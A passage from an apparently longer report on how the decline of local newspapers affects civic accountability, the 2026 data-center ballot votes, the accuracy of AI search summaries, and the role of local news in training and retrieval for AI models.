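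In a later version of their paper, Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido found that turnout remained lower through 2010, while the other effects faded. In *Do Newspapers Matter?*, Clement (2011) quotes their estimate that the closure reduced the number of voters by 59% to 92% in a town that got all its coverage from the Post, compared with a town that got none. But even the least reliant town got more than half its coverage from the Post in 2004, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

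### Legislators with more and less press coverage

Comparing places that all have newspapers is another way to avoid confusing the effects of a newspaper's closure with those of a town's decline. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) does this for the US House of Representatives. A newspaper whose readers mostly live in one district covers that district's representative closely, while a newspaper with readers in many districts splits its coverage among their representatives. How well a newspaper's circulation area matches a congressional district depends largely on where the boundaries happen to fall.

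Where newspaper markets matched congressional districts poorly, voters were less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. Representatives with less coverage also did less for their districts. They were less likely, for example, to appear as witnesses at congressional hearings.

*Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) applied the method to state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. For each newspaper in a district, Myers multiplied its share of local newspaper sales by the share of its readers who live there, then added the results to get the district's score. In Milwaukee, the Journal Sentinel has 81% of sales, but 6% of its readers live in the city, so it contributes 0.05 to the score. The Wisconsin State Journal also has 81% of sales in Madison, but 24% of its readers live there, so it contributes 0.19.

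| Outcome in state legislatures | Average | Change when the score rises by 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who can name their state legislator | 10% | +2.9 percentage points |
| Presidential voters who skip the legislative race | 4% | −0.6 percentage points |
| Floor votes that a legislator misses | 3.3% | −0.3 percentage points |

Legislators in districts with scores 0.19 higher also sponsored about two more bills.

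Myers tested whether people in well-matched districts were simply more interested in politics. They were not measurably more likely to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress and the state legislature, or measurably less likely to skip US Senate races, which supports the view that local coverage made the difference.

Myers also found that coverage helped incumbents, contrary to the Cincinnati results. A 0.19 increase in the score raised the advantage of holding a seat from about four percentage points of the vote to five. Newspapers can expose an incumbent's failures, but they also make the incumbent's name familiar, and which effect is larger may differ between a town council and a state legislature. Since the Cincinnati estimates are so imprecise, they are weak evidence that losing a newspaper generally protects incumbents.

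### Company violations, corruption and crime

Newspapers may also discourage companies from breaking the law. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that violations at local facilities of publicly traded companies rose by 1.1% in the three years after a closure, while penalties rose by 15.2%. The data cover 26,450 federal violations at 10,647 facilities, such as factories, stores and mines, between 2000 and 2017. The 15.2% is the increase in penalties for violations of all kinds, including workplace safety and labor violations, though Rebuild Local News describes it as an increase in environmental violations.

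Heese and colleagues compared these facilities with others in places that had not lost a newspaper, including facilities of the same companies. The increase was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and among large companies and those that the local press covered heavily. This makes a local slump a less likely explanation, because a slump would probably have affected less prominent companies in the same county too.

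The study counts only violations that federal agencies detected. If newspapers had been helping the agencies find violations, some would have gone unnoticed after a closure, and the true increase would be larger than the study found.

George Mason University's *Are US news deserts hothouses of corruption?* (2024) describes research by Brad Greenwood and Ted Matherly, who found that political corruption also increased after local papers closed. In Columbia Journalism Review, they write that they compared changes across federal court districts, adjusting for economic conditions. They also report there that they found the same pattern in Brazil, which lost 65 dailies between 2011 and 2021. However, their US measure is based on federal enforcement, so it also depends on how actively prosecutors pursue corruption.

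*The Hidden Costs of News Deserts* (Fullerton Observer, 2026) describes an analysis of American counties from 1990 to 2016 in the Journal of Regional Science. Counties that became news deserts had modest increases in property and victimless crime, lower turnout in presidential elections and more political polarization, but no detectable increase in violent crime.

Crime figures may become less reliable when a local newspaper closes, which could hide some of the change in crime. *As local newspapers disappear, police accountability suffers* (Richter, 2026) describes University at Buffalo research that links the loss of local papers to weaker police accountability. Joshua Khavis, an accounting professor at the university, says that officials may face fewer consequences for misreporting crimes and causes of death.

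Readers do not seem to replace a closed local paper with national news. *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (Dudley, 2026) describes a June study in *Communication Research*, which found that people who lost their local paper also read less mainstream national news and turned to more partisan sources.

Online local news may be a better substitute for newspapers now than it was during most of these studies. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of closures between states with high and low internet use, and Greenwood and Matherly found that online outlets did not deter corruption the way newspapers had. But Rebuild Local News acknowledges that newer sites such as Spotlight PA, which investigates government in Pennsylvania, may have become effective watchdogs.

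### When a newspaper shrinks instead of closing

Most newsrooms lose reporters for years before they close, if they close at all. The United States had about 40 reporters per 100,000 people in 2002 and now has 8.2, according to *Written Testimony of Steven Waldman, President of Rebuild Local News* (2026). AI summaries would usually add to this gradual loss.

Some of the closures that Gao and colleagues studied were partial. Of the 296 newspapers that dropped out of their data, 152 had reduced publication to fewer than four days a week, often alongside other cuts. Excluding these papers did not significantly change the estimated effect on borrowing costs. This suggests cutting back may have had an effect similar to closing, since a much weaker effect would have pulled down the average.

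The studies of legislators apply more directly, because they compare more coverage with less. In Myers's data, a newspaper published about 16 more articles about a legislator when the share of its readers in the legislator's district was 15 percentage points higher. Losing one political reporter could easily reduce coverage by that much.

*The Decline of Local News and Its Effects* (Hayes and Lawless, 2018) found that as coverage of local politics declined between 2010 and 2014, voters became less likely to know who represented them in Congress or to have an opinion of that person, according to Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News*.

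Staff cuts may also affect who runs for mayor. Nieman Lab describes a study of 11 California newspapers that found less competitive mayoral races, and possibly lower turnout, in cities whose papers had cut staff most sharply. The small sample makes it harder to rule out that economic trouble affected both the newsrooms and the elections.

The effects of recent cuts may take years to appear. If bond markets still react as slowly as Gao and colleagues assumed, closures in 2026 would not fully affect borrowing costs until about 2029.

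#### Which reporting goes first

A loss of revenue would do much less harm to public life if newspapers cut celebrity news and kept the city hall reporter. The available evidence does not show that newspapers cut coverage in a consistent order.

Gao and colleagues counted articles in newspapers that later closed. Until two years before closing, the average paper published about 150 articles a year on local government budgets and about 750 mentioning football. Government articles fell to 130 in the year before the closure and 80 in the year of the closure. Football articles fell by a similar proportion, so the papers apparently neither cut government coverage first nor protected it. Some of the final drop may have occurred because papers closed partway through the year. The counts also give an investigation the same weight as a short meeting notice.

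Recent layoffs have been less even. McClatchy cut city hall reporters at some papers and the whole sports staff at another. The Washington Post announced in early 2026 that it would cut its metro staff by 70% and its overall staff by about a third. According to Waldman, the Post's editors noted that search traffic had halved in three years, but that does not explain why the metro staff was cut so much more than the staff overall.

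The articles that newspapers stop producing may also differ from the ones that lose search visits. AI Overviews take more clicks from guides and other informational pages than from council news, but advertising on the informational pages can help pay for council coverage. A newspaper could therefore lose money on its property-tax guide and respond by leaving the council reporter's job vacant.

### Whether AI tools can make up for lost reporters

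AI tools also make some reporting cheaper. They can transcribe a public meeting, search the transcript for names and draft a summary, so one reporter could follow several councils. Waldman, who is worried about AI's effect on local news, told a Senate committee that newsrooms are using it to provide "more coverage for less money", but he gave no figures for the savings.

Under the high estimate, AI Overviews would cost the earlier example site, with a million page views a month, about $21,000 in the first year, including subscriptions. A reporter who earns $60,000 and works 2,000 hours a year costs $30 an hour, so the tools would have to save 700 hours to make up the loss. In a newsroom of three, that is between four and five hours a week for each reporter, before counting the cost of the software and the time needed to check its work. That seems achievable for reporters who spend much of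 their week in meetings, but less so for those who mainly interview people or read court files.

The savings benefit readers only if the newsroom spends them on reporting. Rewriting existing stories at different lengths, as one of McClatchy's tools does, adds no new facts about a city council.

Rebuild Local News describes a scandal in Bell, California, whose local paper had closed in the late 1990s. The city manager's salary rose from $72,000 in 1993 to $787,637. Officials approved the raises at public meetings, but the public learned of them only in 2010, after Los Angeles Times reporters requested the contracts. A program that read every agenda and transcript might have found the votes years earlier, if the documents included the amounts and somebody followed up on its alerts.

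In Harvey, Illinois, which had gone decades without its own newspaper, officials sold bonds between 2008 and 2010 to pay for a hotel and diverted at least $1.7 million to the city's general expenses. The comptroller received about $269,000 in undisclosed payments. A meeting transcript would probably not have revealed those payments, so a reporter would have needed financial records or a source willing to talk.

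## The 2026 data-center votes and how people learn about AI

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Political Wire quotes this count from CNBC in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in all but one measure.

To judge a data-center project, residents need to know how much water and power it will use, who will pay for that power, and what tax breaks the owner has received. In the cases where it is clearest who uncovered these facts, local reporters found many of them, sometimes only after officials had approved the project. AI summaries can bring such facts to people who never read a local paper, but only if somebody has recorded them.

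### What voters decided

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory, so officials don't have to follow the results.

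Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that citizens started more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters overall opposed data-center development. Mahoney also writes that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. That overstates the results, because an advisory vote does neither and the Wisconsin measure leaves each decision to a later vote.

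### What Harwood's voters could read

Harwood is a town of about 800 people outside Fargo. Its city council had approved a 280-megawatt data center by Applied Digital, a Texas company, more than a year before the vote. The town was therefore not voting on whether to have one, though news stories described the result as a vote for data centers.

The measure would have applied only to future projects. It would have required an independent review of a large project's technical information, at least one public hearing, and written findings before the city could approve the project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105.

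*The “Done Deal”* (2026), by the Western Organization of Resource Councils (WORC), gives the most detailed account of the original approval. WORC helps residents organize around development projects, and its account favors the opponents. It credits Fargo's daily newspaper, The Forum, with revealing that Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, and several Fargo officials had signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital.

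| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early July | Hankey and Fargo officials sign the agreements and tour another Applied Digital site |
| August 18 | Applied Digital announces the $3 billion project |
| About August 25 | The Forum reports the agreements |
| September 2 | More than 100 people attend the zoning meetings, many of them to object |
| September 10 | The council gives final approval |

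Residents had 23 days between the announcement and the final vote, enough time for a weekly newspaper to publish three or four issues. The Forum's story on the agreements came out about a week after the announcement.

The financial terms also became public through the dispute with Fargo. Applied Digital had considered building there, but a company representative said it changed its mind after learning it would have to pay franchise fees. Fargo charges these fees to everyone who uses electricity, and they would have helped pay for the roads and other infrastructure the data center needed. Hankey argued that if Harwood refused the project, Fargo would annex the land and take the tax revenue.

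Harwood's voters had plenty of news coverage of the measure. Besides The Forum, the local broadcasters KVRR and KFGO covered it two months before the vote, in *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (KFGO, 2026). Yet three-quarters of voters rejected the measure, which was meant to prevent another rushed approval.

Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, partly blames its defeat on the ballot summary, which he says officials rewrote to make the proposal sound more burdensome. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) adds that the regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against the measure. Swartz was on the losing side, and some voters may have wanted the tax revenue or thought the extra reviews unnecessary. Harwood is only one town, but its result suggests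 that local reporting doesn't reliably push voters toward tighter control of AI companies.

### Who found the water, tax and permit terms

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Data Centers in the Land of Diminished Local News* (2026) describes how reporters uncovered details of two data-center projects near the Texas-New Mexico border. Neither state had a data-center measure on the November ballot, but the cases show how much work such reporting takes.

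In 2023 El Paso, Texas, made a deal with Wurldwide LLC, a holding company for Meta, that gave Meta 35 years of tax breaks. None of the city's several newspapers and broadcasters noticed the deal at the time. Diego Mendoza-Moyers, who covers energy for the nonprofit site El Paso Matters, now thinks he should have read the agendas of the council and the water utility more closely.

He later reported that the utility expects the data center to use about 400,000 gallons of water a day, less than 0.4% of the 110 million gallons the utility's system supplies. Meta's contract allows up to 750,000 gallons, or about 0.7%. Such figures can make a project look less harmful than residents feared.

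The effect on power prices is harder to predict. Meta has agreed to pay for a new power plant for one to five years. After that, El Paso's other customers would share the cost if state regulators approve.

OpenAI and Oracle are behind Project Jupiter, a development in neighboring Doña Ana County, New Mexico, although the first announcement mentioned neither company. Heath Haussamen, who runs his own news site, used public-records requests to confirm that nondisclosure agreements existed. Joshua Bowling of the nonprofit site SourceNM read the air-quality permit applications and reported that the project would emit more greenhouse gases than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined.

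### Whether data centers go where reporters are scarce

Half of American data-center projects are in communities with too few reporters to examine the projects' costs and benefits, according to *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Where Local Journalists Aren't* (Baker, 2026). Baker, who works for the advocacy group Rebuild Local News, matched a national database of data centers with an index of how many local journalists work in each area.

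The finding means that many communities face these decisions with little reporting. It does not establish that companies choose places because they have little reporting. Data centers need land and power, and cheap land tends to be in rural areas, which have lost many of their newspapers. The figure of one half also needs to be compared with the share of all similar communities that have too few reporters. If that share is also half, data centers are no more common in communities with too few reporters than elsewhere.

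Haussamen believes some companies look for news deserts because they face less scrutiny there. He covers one of these projects closely, but he is inferring the companies' motives.

Secrecy agreements are better documented. Sociology professor Erik Bonds and his student Viktor Newby studied 31 data centers in Virginia and found that at least 25 involved nondisclosure agreements with local governments. *Watching Wisconsin's Secretive Data Centers* (Karr, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that routinely require them. In Harwood, such an agreement helped keep the plan from the public for about six weeks, even though the next city had a daily newspaper.

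### What an AI summary can tell a voter

If a Harwood resident had asked a search engine what the measure would change, an AI system could have retrieved the full text from the city's website and explained it in plain language. That might have helped voters who otherwise had only the disputed ballot summary. When a public document answers a question, an AI summary can be useful even if no reporter has written about the subject.

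If the same resident had asked in early August 2025 whether the mayor had signed an agreement with a data-center company, no published page would have contained the answer. A good system would report that it had found nothing, but a worse one might give general information about data centers, and the resident might not notice that the local fact was missing.

The New York Times reported that a Meta data center in Georgia uses around 500,000 gallons of water a day. An AI summary could cite that figure accurately, but residents of another town would not learn from it how much water their own project would use or whether their water system could supply it.

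Sometimes voters need a fact that only a few local pages contain. In Piqua, Ohio, residents voted on whether to ban data centers and whether to remove three city commissioners. Mobley (2026), in *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute*, reported for the public radio station WYSO that voters had to take an extra step to vote in the recall. An AI summary based on general pages about voting in Ohio could have been correct for most of the state and still caused a Piqua resident to miss the recall vote. Both the ban and the recall passed (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*).

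### How accurate the summaries are

Xu and colleagues tested whether the pages cited in AI Overviews support the claims in them. They used a language model to split 7,491 Overviews into factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support.

| Result | Share of claims | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
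| The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | A particular website sold tickets for the Coachella festival |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the source describes a flyby) |
| The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024 |

The average Overview contained 13 claims, so between one and two of them lacked support. About 42% of Overviews had no unsupported claims, but in 3%, more than half of the claims were unsupported.

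The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, so a claim that came from a YouTube video would appear unsupported. If every such claim in an Overview that cited one of these sites was in fact supported there, the rate would fall to 5.3%. The language model's verdicts seem reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked, and both errors favored Google.

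A claim can have support and still be wrong. If an Overview repeated Mahoney's statement that voters outside Harwood had banned or halted data centers everywhere, the audit would count it as supported. A claim may also be true even if no cited page mentions it.

The results for politics were better than average, with 93.7% of claims supported. But the audit used nationally trending queries, and questions about one town's tax agreement may produce more errors because fewer pages discuss it.

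The audit's searches about school closings were the closest it came to local questions. Only 76.9% of claims in the jobs and education category had support, but the figure rose to 87.7% without these searches. School districts update their closing notices from minute to minute, so the researchers often compared an Overview with a later version of the page. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how often Google was wrong.

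Journalists found more problems when they judged whole answers from AI assistants. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The 45% is not comparable with the 11% in the audit, because an answer with one serious error counts as a problem even if it also makes a dozen correct claims. Companies have also since replaced the models the broadcasters tested.

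#### The quality of the sources

Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the sites cited in Overviews with that of the sites in the ordinary results on the same page. They used scores from 0 to 1 that combine expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, The New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41.

| Links compared for the same searches | Average score of Overview sources | Average score of ordinary results |
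|---|---|---|
| First ordinary result | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| First three results | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| First ten results | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| All results on the first page | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The Overviews' sources were more credible than the full page of results partly because half of the ordinary links led to social media, video sites and forums, compared with 14% of the links in Overviews. But people click mostly on the highest results, which were slightly more credible than the Overviews' sources. Someone who would have clicked on the first result therefore doesn't get better sources by reading the Overview instead.

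In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo had instead found that the sources in Overviews were less credible than ordinary results. They used broader credibility categories and a fixed set of questions, and collected their data earlier. The categories probably don't fully explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues still found an advantage for Overviews over the full page when they used ratings from the same database.

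The audit found little relationship between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of the summaries' claims they supported. A summary may therefore cite a respected newspaper for a claim the newspaper did not report.

### Effects on opinions and attention

AI summaries can change people's political opinions. Xu and colleagues cite a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted participants' attitudes and support for policies. This does not mean that the summaries misled them, since an accurate newspaper article can also change a reader's mind. The effect is a problem if a summary leaves out facts that would have moved the reader in the other direction.

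A small shift in votes would probably not have changed most of the data-center results. In Harwood, 111 of the 430 voters would have had to switch sides for the measure to pass. A small shift could more easily change the result of a close vote on a similar measure.

AI answers might also narrow what people read about, or leave them with less news in common. The Washington Post tested this on its website between October 1 and November 7, 2024. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analyzed the results for 37,561 readers. When readers first used the site's search box, the Post randomly assigned them to see either ordinary results or the same results with an AI answer above them. Each answer cited up to five Post articles.

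The researchers sorted the articles into topics and defined shared information as the quarter of topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group. Readers who saw AI answers consumed 69% more of this information and spread their attention over more subjects.

| | Ordinary search | Search with AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers reached by shared topics, counting AI answers | 37% | 55% |
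| Readers reached by shared topics, counting only opened articles | 37% | 35% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Average share of reading on the ten most popular topics | 41% | 37% |

The effective number of topics measures how widely a reader spreads their attention. A reader who divides it equally among five topics scores five, while one who spends most of it on a single topic scores much lower.

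The increase in shared information depends on counting every AI answer that appeared on screen as read. Some people may have skipped the answers or read only the first line. The researchers also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, not from its text. When they counted only the articles people opened, shared topics reached no more readers than before.

Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search when they saw AI answers, but they searched 29% more often, so each reader opened about 6% more articles overall. A local newspaper might therefore benefit from putting AI answers on its own site. Google's AI Overviews might not have the same effect. Lee and colleagues point out that additional searches on an outside service may keep people on that service. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw Overviews did not search noticeably more and clicked on fewer results.

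People who search the Post's archive are also probably more interested in news than the average voter, and the archive contains far more reporting than a county weekly could produce.

### When AI companies answer questions about AI

Google produces AI Overviews and operates data centers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is behind Project Jupiter. A resident deciding whether to support a data center may therefore get information about it from a company that would profit from its approval.

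Such a company could influence the answer without saying anything false. It could mention the promised jobs before the tax breaks, cite the developer's website instead of a critical report, or show no summary at all. Google does not publish its criteria for showing an Overview, so outsiders can't easily tell an editorial choice from an accident of the software.

In the audit, the cited pages supported nearly 94% of the claims about politics, which is some evidence against widespread distortion. But the audit did not examine whether Overviews selected facts fairly or compare answers about Google's interests with answers about other subjects, and neither did the Post's experiment. The November results do not settle the matter either. Voters opposed data centers despite the wide use of AI search, but the margin might have been larger or smaller without it.

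A fair test would involve asking several AI systems about the costs and benefits of real projects whose terms are public. Comparing Google's answers about its own data centers with its answers about a competitor's would reveal favoritism toward Google, but not a bias toward data centers in general, which all the companies might share because they all need them. To detect that bias, researchers would also have to ask about projects such as factories and warehouses with similar tax breaks and water use, and check whether the answers mentioned those costs more often than the answers about data centers did.

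Withholding information may matter more than slanting it. A reporter for The Oregonian told Columbia Journalism Review that he still cannot get the forecasts of Google's future water use in The Dalles, Oregon. If Google and the city keep those forecasts private, AI summaries from any company will lack them, even if the designers want to be fair.

Local news organizations have conflicts of interest too. Three New Mexico newspapers ran front-page advertisements from a group promoting Project Jupiter, and Bowling could not establish who was behind the group. Haussamen disclosed in his coverage that he is married to a state representative who supports the project, which lets readers take it into account. An AI Overview about a Google data center could easily carry a similar notice.

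### People who would not have read a local paper

The best argument for AI summaries is that they may inform people local newspapers do not reach. Most Americans do not pay for news, but someone who would never subscribe to a newspaper may still search Google about a ballot measure the night before an election. For that person, a short, mostly correct answer could be much better than nothing.

The Post's trial gives this argument some support. Among readers in the AI group who had not opened an article on any of the widely read topics, AI answers showed such topics to about 20%. However, the trial measured what appeared on people's screens, not what they remembered or whether it helped them make a decision.

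The benefit also depends on what the person would otherwise have read. People probably learn more from an Overview than from reading nothing, but if it replaces a full article, they may miss an important condition, such as the fact that Harwood's measure would not have affected the existing data center.

Even without AI summaries, local reporting can reach people who don't read newspapers. In Doña Ana County, residents shared Haussamen's articles on Facebook, and strangers in the grocery store told him they had been trying to understand Project Jupiter and had found nobody else covering it. An AI summary could have reached some of the same people, but it would have had to rely on his articles for several of the facts they wanted.

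## Local reporting as a source for AI models

AI companies use local reporting for training and retrieval. Old articles are part of the training data, from which a model learns language and facts about the past. New articles are used in retrieval, when a search engine or chatbot fetches current pages to answer a question. Losing most local newspapers would probably do little harm to training, since their articles are a tiny share of the text. It would harm retrieval more, because the local paper's page may be the only one that reports a county board's vote.

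### How much training text comes from news

Researchers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest AI companies don't publish their training data, so the estimates come from open corpora, collections of text that anyone can download. Most of these corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, with duplicates and junk removed, into 24 formats. News articles made up 9.0%, behind personal blogs (22.9%) and product pages (11.5%). Journalism's full share is somewhat higher, because editorials, obituaries and long features were counted in a different category.

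Developers usually filter such text again before training, and the filters remove news faster than other formats.

| Text | News articles | Press releases and other organizational news |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| After a filter that favors educational pages | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| After a filter that favors text resembling GPT-4 conversations | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Mixture predicted to score best on two standard tests | 3.1% | 0.6% |

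For the last row, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of text and used the results to predict the best mixture. The two tests cover academic subjects and common sense. Neither covers local facts such as a county's budget, so a developer who chose text this way could discard those facts without lowering the scores.

Common Crawl also keeps a separate archive of news sites. *Infini-News* (2026) counts 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026 in it, or about 1.19 trillion tokens. For comparison, FineWeb, a widely used English corpus, has more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) found that 44% of the articles in a six-month sample of the news archive were in English. If that share holds for the whole archive, its English text is about 3.5% of the size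 of FineWeb. Some of it isn't news, since Nike's website supplied over 92,000 of the "articles".

None of these counts separates local newspapers from national ones. *3DLNews* (2024) collected about a million links from more than 14,000 American local outlets, but it found them through search results and Twitter, so they are only a sample of what the outlets published.

A rough calculation puts local newspapers' share of FineWeb at 0.8%. If each of the 937 American dailies published 20 articles a day and each of the 4,482 other papers published 20 a week, they would produce 11.5 million articles a year. At 879 tokens each, the average in the news archive, those articles would total about 120 billion tokens over the 12 years that the corpus covers. This assumes that Common Crawl copied every article and no filter removed any. Paywalls and filters would lower the figure, while local broadcasters'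 websites and papers that have since closed would raise it.

### What happened when researchers removed the news

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how much models need news by training some without it. They trained one model on a full corpus of educational web pages and another on the same corpus without any site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about 4% more.

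Leaving out the news made almost no difference to the models' average scores on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which were 42.5%, 42.8% and 42.6%. But the models trained without the blocked sites were worse at rejecting false statements written to mislead them, and Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models reject such statements.

They also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without news answered 27.3%. Fan and colleagues treat this as a loss of specific knowledge, but a gap of 1.6 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). A larger model from another developer scored 36.4%. Models that remember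 so few individual facts are weak evidence of what larger ones would lose.

Fan and colleagues think the news made so little difference because other websites repeat it. When they removed the sites that block crawlers, the number of documents sharing a long passage with a New York Times article fell by only about a quarter. Few sites reprint a weekly newspaper's story about a road contract, so the finding may not apply to local facts.

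Researchers could test this by removing local newspapers from a training corpus and asking the resulting models about particular places. Suitable questions already exist in *MAPLE* (2026), which includes 18,700 built from news in 17 countries, and *LocalBench* (2025), which tests knowledge of American counties.

### Why retrieval depends on single pages

A model trains on billions of pages, so deleting one rarely matters, but when a chatbot looks up pages to answer a question, a single page can supply the whole answer. If a newspaper is the only source for school closing dates and it stops publishing, better training will not help the chatbot find the next date.

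Even when local pages exist, AI systems may not use them. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared the news that search engines and language models returned in nine countries. Every model gave local users a smaller share of domestic news than the average search engine did. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes answered questions in languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Turkish using sources in another language, which mattered most when the question was about local news. Both studies compare countries, so they offer only indirect evidence about American counties.

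### When a story stops paying for itself

Suppose a story costs $1,500 to report and brings in $1,800 from advertising and subscriptions, for a profit of $300. If AI summaries reduce that revenue by 20%, the story earns $1,440 and loses $60. A newsroom that expects each story to pay for itself will no longer report it unless an AI company pays at least $60 to license it. Restoring the original profit would require a license fee of $360.

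A 20% loss is much larger than the earlier estimate for Overviews, which was 1% to 6% of all visits for a site that gets a third of its visits from search. At a 6% loss, the same story would earn $1,692 and still make a profit. Only stories that had been earning less than about $1,596 would fail to cover their costs. Many investigations never covered their costs, and newspapers fund them with the profit from other pages. For those investigations to break even, a license would have to pay much more than the revenue lost to AI.

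Suppose a local story will be reported only if AI companies pay $60 to license it, and two companies would each gain $50 from being able to answer questions with it. If they split the license evenly, each comes out $20 ahead. But if one company pays the full $60, it loses $10 while its rival gains $50 without paying. Each company does best by waiting for the other to pay, and if both wait, nobody reports the story. A company that would gain $100 on its own might pay the full $60, but it would still prefer that its rival pay.

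Publishers have difficulty keeping published facts from companies that haven't paid for them. Copyright protects an article's wording, but anyone can repeat its facts. Publishers can block the crawlers of companies that don't pay. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked those of its competitors. A blocked company can still get the facts from other sites that repeat them. Blocking might work better for a county weekly, whose stories few others repeat, but fewer people ask about the county, so access to those stories is worth less.

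Local reporting may be worth far more to residents than to any AI company. Research on newspaper closures suggests that a local paper keeps its county's borrowing costs down, which saves taxpayers money. An AI company earns nothing from those savings, so it has no commercial reason to pay for them in a license fee.

### The parallel with Stack Overflow

AI products could damage their own supply of text. If people get answers from a model, they visit or contribute to the original websites less. Those sites then publish less, and later models have less new human writing to learn from.

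The best-studied example is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) found that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, so the study compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. It attributed a 15.6% fall in posts to ChatGPT. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that later work by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the decline at 25%.

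*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examined questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that the decline was concentrated in easier subjects and those the site already covered extensively. Harder and less common questions declined less, which means that much of the missing text was text that models needed least.

Other forums may not have declined. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with other Reddit communities. Its estimate rules out a fall of more than 3.4% after ChatGPT's launch.

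Local news could shrink in a different way from both sites. Programmers stopped posting some questions on Stack Overflow because ChatGPT could answer them, but ChatGPT can't answer a question about last night's council meeting until somebody reports on it. Unlike Stack Overflow's volunteers, however, reporters need salaries, so a local newspaper could lose the money for its reporting while its readers still wanted all of it.

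Publishers have also begun to withhold text that already exists. *terms.txt* (2026) cites research on three large corpora showing that sites had placed almost no restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of all tokens and more than a quarter of tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Text from these sites is likely to be more current, so the loss is greater than if the same share of tokens had been restricted at random.

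### Training on model-written text

If human writers publish less, developers could train models on text generated by other models, known as synthetic data. Repeating this over several generations can cause model collapse, in which each new model performs worse than the last.

Rare facts are especially likely to disappear when AI models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose a fact appears on one page in 10,000, as facts about small towns often do, and each new model learns only from 10,000 pages written by the previous one. Even if every model repeats facts exactly as often as it encountered them, there is a 37% chance that the first batch leaves this fact out, in which case no later model can recover it. After five rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is 73%.

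*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a related result for data that follow a bell curve. It measures the gap between the model's output and the real data on a scale from 0 to 1. After T rounds in which synthetic data fully replace real data, the average gap is at least

1 − exp(−T²d / 128πn),

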